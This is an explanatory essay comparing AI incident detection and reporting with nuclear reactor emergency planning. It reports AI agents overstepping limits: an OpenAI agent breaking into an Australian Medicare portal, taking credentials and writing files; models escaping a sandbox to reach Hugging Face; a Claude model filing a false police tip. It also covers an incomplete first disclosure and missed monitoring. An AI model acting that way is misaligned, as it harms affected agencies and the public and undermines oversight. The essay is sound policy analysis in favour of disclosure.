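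Under the EU AI Act, the provider of an AI system for certain sensitive uses, such as hiring, makes the first judgment about whether the system is "high-risk". A system is not high-risk if it meets one of several conditions, such as performing only a narrow procedural task, and does not pose a significant risk of harm. It is then not subject to the incident reporting that the Act requires for high-risk systems. The Act's main duties for high-risk systems in these uses begin in December 2027 at the earliest.

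### What OpenAI has promised

OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, published *Our framework for reporting model misalignment* on September 16, 2026, along with six incident reports. The framework sets out how the company will track, investigate and disclose misalignment, meaning model behavior that conflicts with what its developers intended. It is voluntary, so OpenAI can narrow it without showing that the risk has fallen.

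In November, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* used the reactor engineers' term "defense in depth" for layers of protection, from sandboxes during research to monitoring after release. It also covered incident response and disclosure. Most of these layers are inside the company, whereas a nuclear emergency plan also prepares people outside the plant.

How a company classifies an event can also affect its response. Earlier in 2026, OpenAI agents, models that carry out tasks on their own using tools such as a web browser, wrote roughly 18,000 posts on a dormant German-language wiki. According to The Next Web's *OpenAI confirms the wiki incident and promises a disclosure framework within weeks*, OpenAI treated this as misalignment, but the response to a July breach of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, followed traditional security procedures.

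OpenAI confirmed the wiki incident only after Reuters reported it. Unnamed employees told Reuters that OpenAI executives had pressured them to keep quiet (Fortune, 2026). OpenAI denied that any of its lawyers had done so. The employees did not link the alleged pressure to a claim that serious failures were unlikely, so their allegation is weak evidence that AI developers are repeating the reactor argument.

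### The breach of the Medicare portal

On June 19, 2026, an OpenAI agent broke into a statistics portal for Medicare, Australia's public health insurance system. OpenAI was training and evaluating an experimental model that lacked some of the safeguards in its public products. Gibson (2026) reports in *OpenAI promises to do better after Australian breaches* that the model's task was to find how much the government spent per person on medicines for skin conditions in Victorian communities.

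The agent first tried and failed to get non-public data from another agency, the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare. It then found that it could run commands on the Medicare server through the public reporting page, without an account or password. It used this access to retrieve internal files and write files of its own in search of the spending figure.

Emails and text messages later tabled in parliament record what happened next. The dates below come from Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) and, for the public announcement, from the Prime Minister of Australia's *Press conference* (2026):

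| Event | Date | Days since the breach |
|---|---|---|
| The agent enters the portal | June 19 | 0 |
| OpenAI's security team has documented the breach | August 12 | 54 |
| OpenAI emails Services Australia, which runs the portal | September 10 | 83 |
| Services Australia's security team notices the email | September 11 | 84 |
| The team confirms the vulnerability | September 15 | 88 |
| The prime minister's office and national cyber officials learn of it | About September 19 | 92 |
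| Prime Minister Anthony Albanese tells the public | September 24 | 97 |

The longest delay was in detection. OpenAI found the breach only because the Hugging Face incident led it to review billions of earlier training and evaluation runs. In the same review, it found other failures that monitoring had missed: its models had also taken data from three other Australian agencies' systems, though some of that data was public.

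OpenAI then took at least 29 days to notify Services Australia. A 15-day limit like California's would have shortened that delay by about two weeks. It would not have shortened the first 54 days, because the 15 days start when the developer discovers the incident.

The email went to an address for security tips from the public, where it sat for almost 36 hours. National officials learned of the breach more than a week after the email arrived. An agreed emergency contact might have saved most of that time, but 83 of the 97 days had passed before OpenAI sent anything.

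OpenAI's first account also proved incomplete. In its September 10 email, OpenAI said its review had found no evidence that the model accessed credentials (the passwords or keys that let someone into a system). Gibson reports that by late September OpenAI was saying the model had retrieved credentials. An agency relying on the email might not have thought to replace them. Early reports are useful even when incomplete, but someone has to keep investigating and correct them.

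The known effects were limited. OpenAI found no access to individual patient records, and Albanese said there was no evidence of a wider compromise of Services Australia's network. But the vulnerability remained for nearly three months, and someone with worse intentions could have used it in that time. Reporting the breach allowed Services Australia to start fixing the weakness, which OpenAI could not do itself.

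In *How we will do better for Australia* (2026), OpenAI apologized for its agents' unauthorized breach of Australian government websites and offered to help governments work out how to identify, disclose and respond to such incidents. Smalley and Greig (2026), in *OpenAI apologizes for agents breaching Australian government websites without authorization*, report that the company acknowledged it should have notified the government promptly. OpenAI also tightened network restrictions and expanded monitoring for its research.

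### The false tip to Philadelphia police

On July 18, Claude Haiku 4.5, a model made by Anthropic, submitted a false tip to a Philadelphia police website about unsolved murders. Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) reports that its assignment was to invent example tasks on randomly selected web pages and carry them out. Anthropic notified the police 81 days later, on October 7, according to CBS News' *Philadelphia police says its unsolved murder website received "false homicide tip"* (2026).

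The police had marked the tip as spam, so it seems to have done little damage, but they still called the delay "unacceptable". A more believable tip could have wasted detectives' time or drawn suspicion to an innocent person. Anthropic could see what its model had submitted, but only the police could tell whether anyone had acted on it, so a developer's belief that an incident was harmless is not a good reason to keep it from the people affected.

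Anthropic later suspended live internet access for all its internal evaluations. Both incidents happened during internal work, so a risk assessment covering only released products would have missed them. Reactor analysts left a similar gap when they studied accidents at full power long before they studied accidents during shutdown.

Long delays also occurred in other cases. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents*, reports that OpenAI rated two of the four incidents "critical" but did not discover or disclose them until months later.

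Neither the Medicare breach nor the Philadelphia tip appears to meet California's definition of a critical safety incident, since neither is known to have injured anyone or caused catastrophic damage. The definition leaves out many smaller failures that could warn of a larger one. Reactor operators, by contrast, must classify and report emergencies long before anyone outside the plant is hurt.

### Planning by governments

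Under California's law, the Office of Emergency Services collects and reviews reports, and from 2027 it must publish an anonymized annual summary. The law's reporting provisions do not require the office to prepare a response with developers or rehearse one, as counties do around a large reactor.

Some researchers want governments to go further. *Capability-Based Planning for AI Crisis Preparedness* (2026) applies a long-standing defense planning method to AI. Planners build abilities that would help in many different emergencies, instead of preparing for one predicted event. The 1978 task force reasoned similarly when it refused to name a single worst reactor accident and considered a range instead.

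China already manages natural disasters, industrial accidents and disease outbreaks in four phases. Officials try to prevent emergencies and prepare for them, watch for early signs, respond when one happens, and then help the affected area rebuild. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025) reports that TC260, the country's cybersecurity standards committee, has adopted the same structure for AI, though much of the technical work remains. In September 2024, prominent AI scientists, including Andrew Yao and Zhang Hongjiang, had called on governments to set up institutions for AI emergency preparedness.

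Australia set up a taskforce and a rapid review after the Medicare breach, and its government plans AI safety legislation for 2027.

### How far the comparison with reactors holds

#### Counting failures without a reactor-year

AI developers have no accepted way to calculate a failure frequency. Unlike a reactor, a language model has no list of separate components whose failure rates an analyst could multiply to find the chance of a cyberattack.

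AI developers have far more operating experience to count than the nuclear industry does. OpenAI's review covered billions of runs, while the world's reactors had accumulated about 15,000 reactor-years of operation by 2012. The upper bound of 3 ÷ N used for reactors also works for AI runs, provided the runs are similar and independent.

Suppose a developer completes 10 million test runs of a new model without a serious incident. At 95 percent confidence, the true rate is below 3 in 10 million. If customers then start a billion runs, the clean record is still consistent with up to 300 serious incidents. If monitoring catches only one serious incident in ten, that upper limit rises to 3,000. A very low failure rate per run can therefore mean regular failures across a whole service.

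The record also applies only to the model and tools that were tested. A reactor's design may stay much the same for decades. A developer can release a new model within months, give it new tools, or run an experimental version with fewer safeguards, and each change makes the earlier evidence less relevant. Deciding in advance that future models need less response would resemble the Clinch River decision, in which the NRC approved a method before anyone had risk figures for the reactor TVA would build. Frequent changes to the system also make it harder to limit the possibility that the analysis is wrong, which matters a great deal for very rare reactor accidents.

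These differences strengthen the case for keeping detection and reporting, because a developer has less basis for trusting a very low estimate.

#### No distance and no neighbors

Officials near a reactor know whom to warn because radiation dose generally falls with distance, but an AI agent can reach any system connected to the internet. In 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic models caused trouble for an Australian health agency, a German-language wiki and an American police department, none of which had any reason to prepare for a failure by the developer involved.

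This weakens the comparison with detailed offsite planning. A developer cannot draw up a separate plan with everyone its models might affect, and AI incidents have no obvious equivalent of a two-mile or ten-mile zone. The NRC's argument for relying on general disaster plans is stronger for AI, since a national cyber agency could take reports from every developer and pass them to whoever is affected. But the agency would need a staffed contact point and the authority to act quickly.

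The closest equivalent of a reactor's small radioactive inventory is a limit on what a model can reach. An agent with no internet access cannot break into a government website, even if it tries. Such a limit can justify a lighter outside response for that use, much as a small possible release justifies a smaller zone. But the limit has to hold when other protections fail, and OpenAI's models escaped a sandbox before they reached Hugging Face. It also does not help with products that need the internet.

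#### The harm at stake and the cost of response

The incidents in Australia and Philadelphia caused little harm, as far as is known, whereas emergency planning zones exist for severe accidents. The two cases are good evidence that developers can be slow to detect and report failures, but they provide little evidence about how many lives or how much money a rehearsed response would save in an AI catastrophe.

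The responses also differ in how much harm they can do. Evacuating a nursing home can kill residents. Telling an agency that its server has a vulnerability takes little effort and rarely hurts anyone, so even a small chance of serious harm can justify it. Shutting down a widely used model is more drastic because hospitals or other services may depend on it. As with evacuation, that is a reason to work out beforehand which services could stop safely and which need a replacement first.
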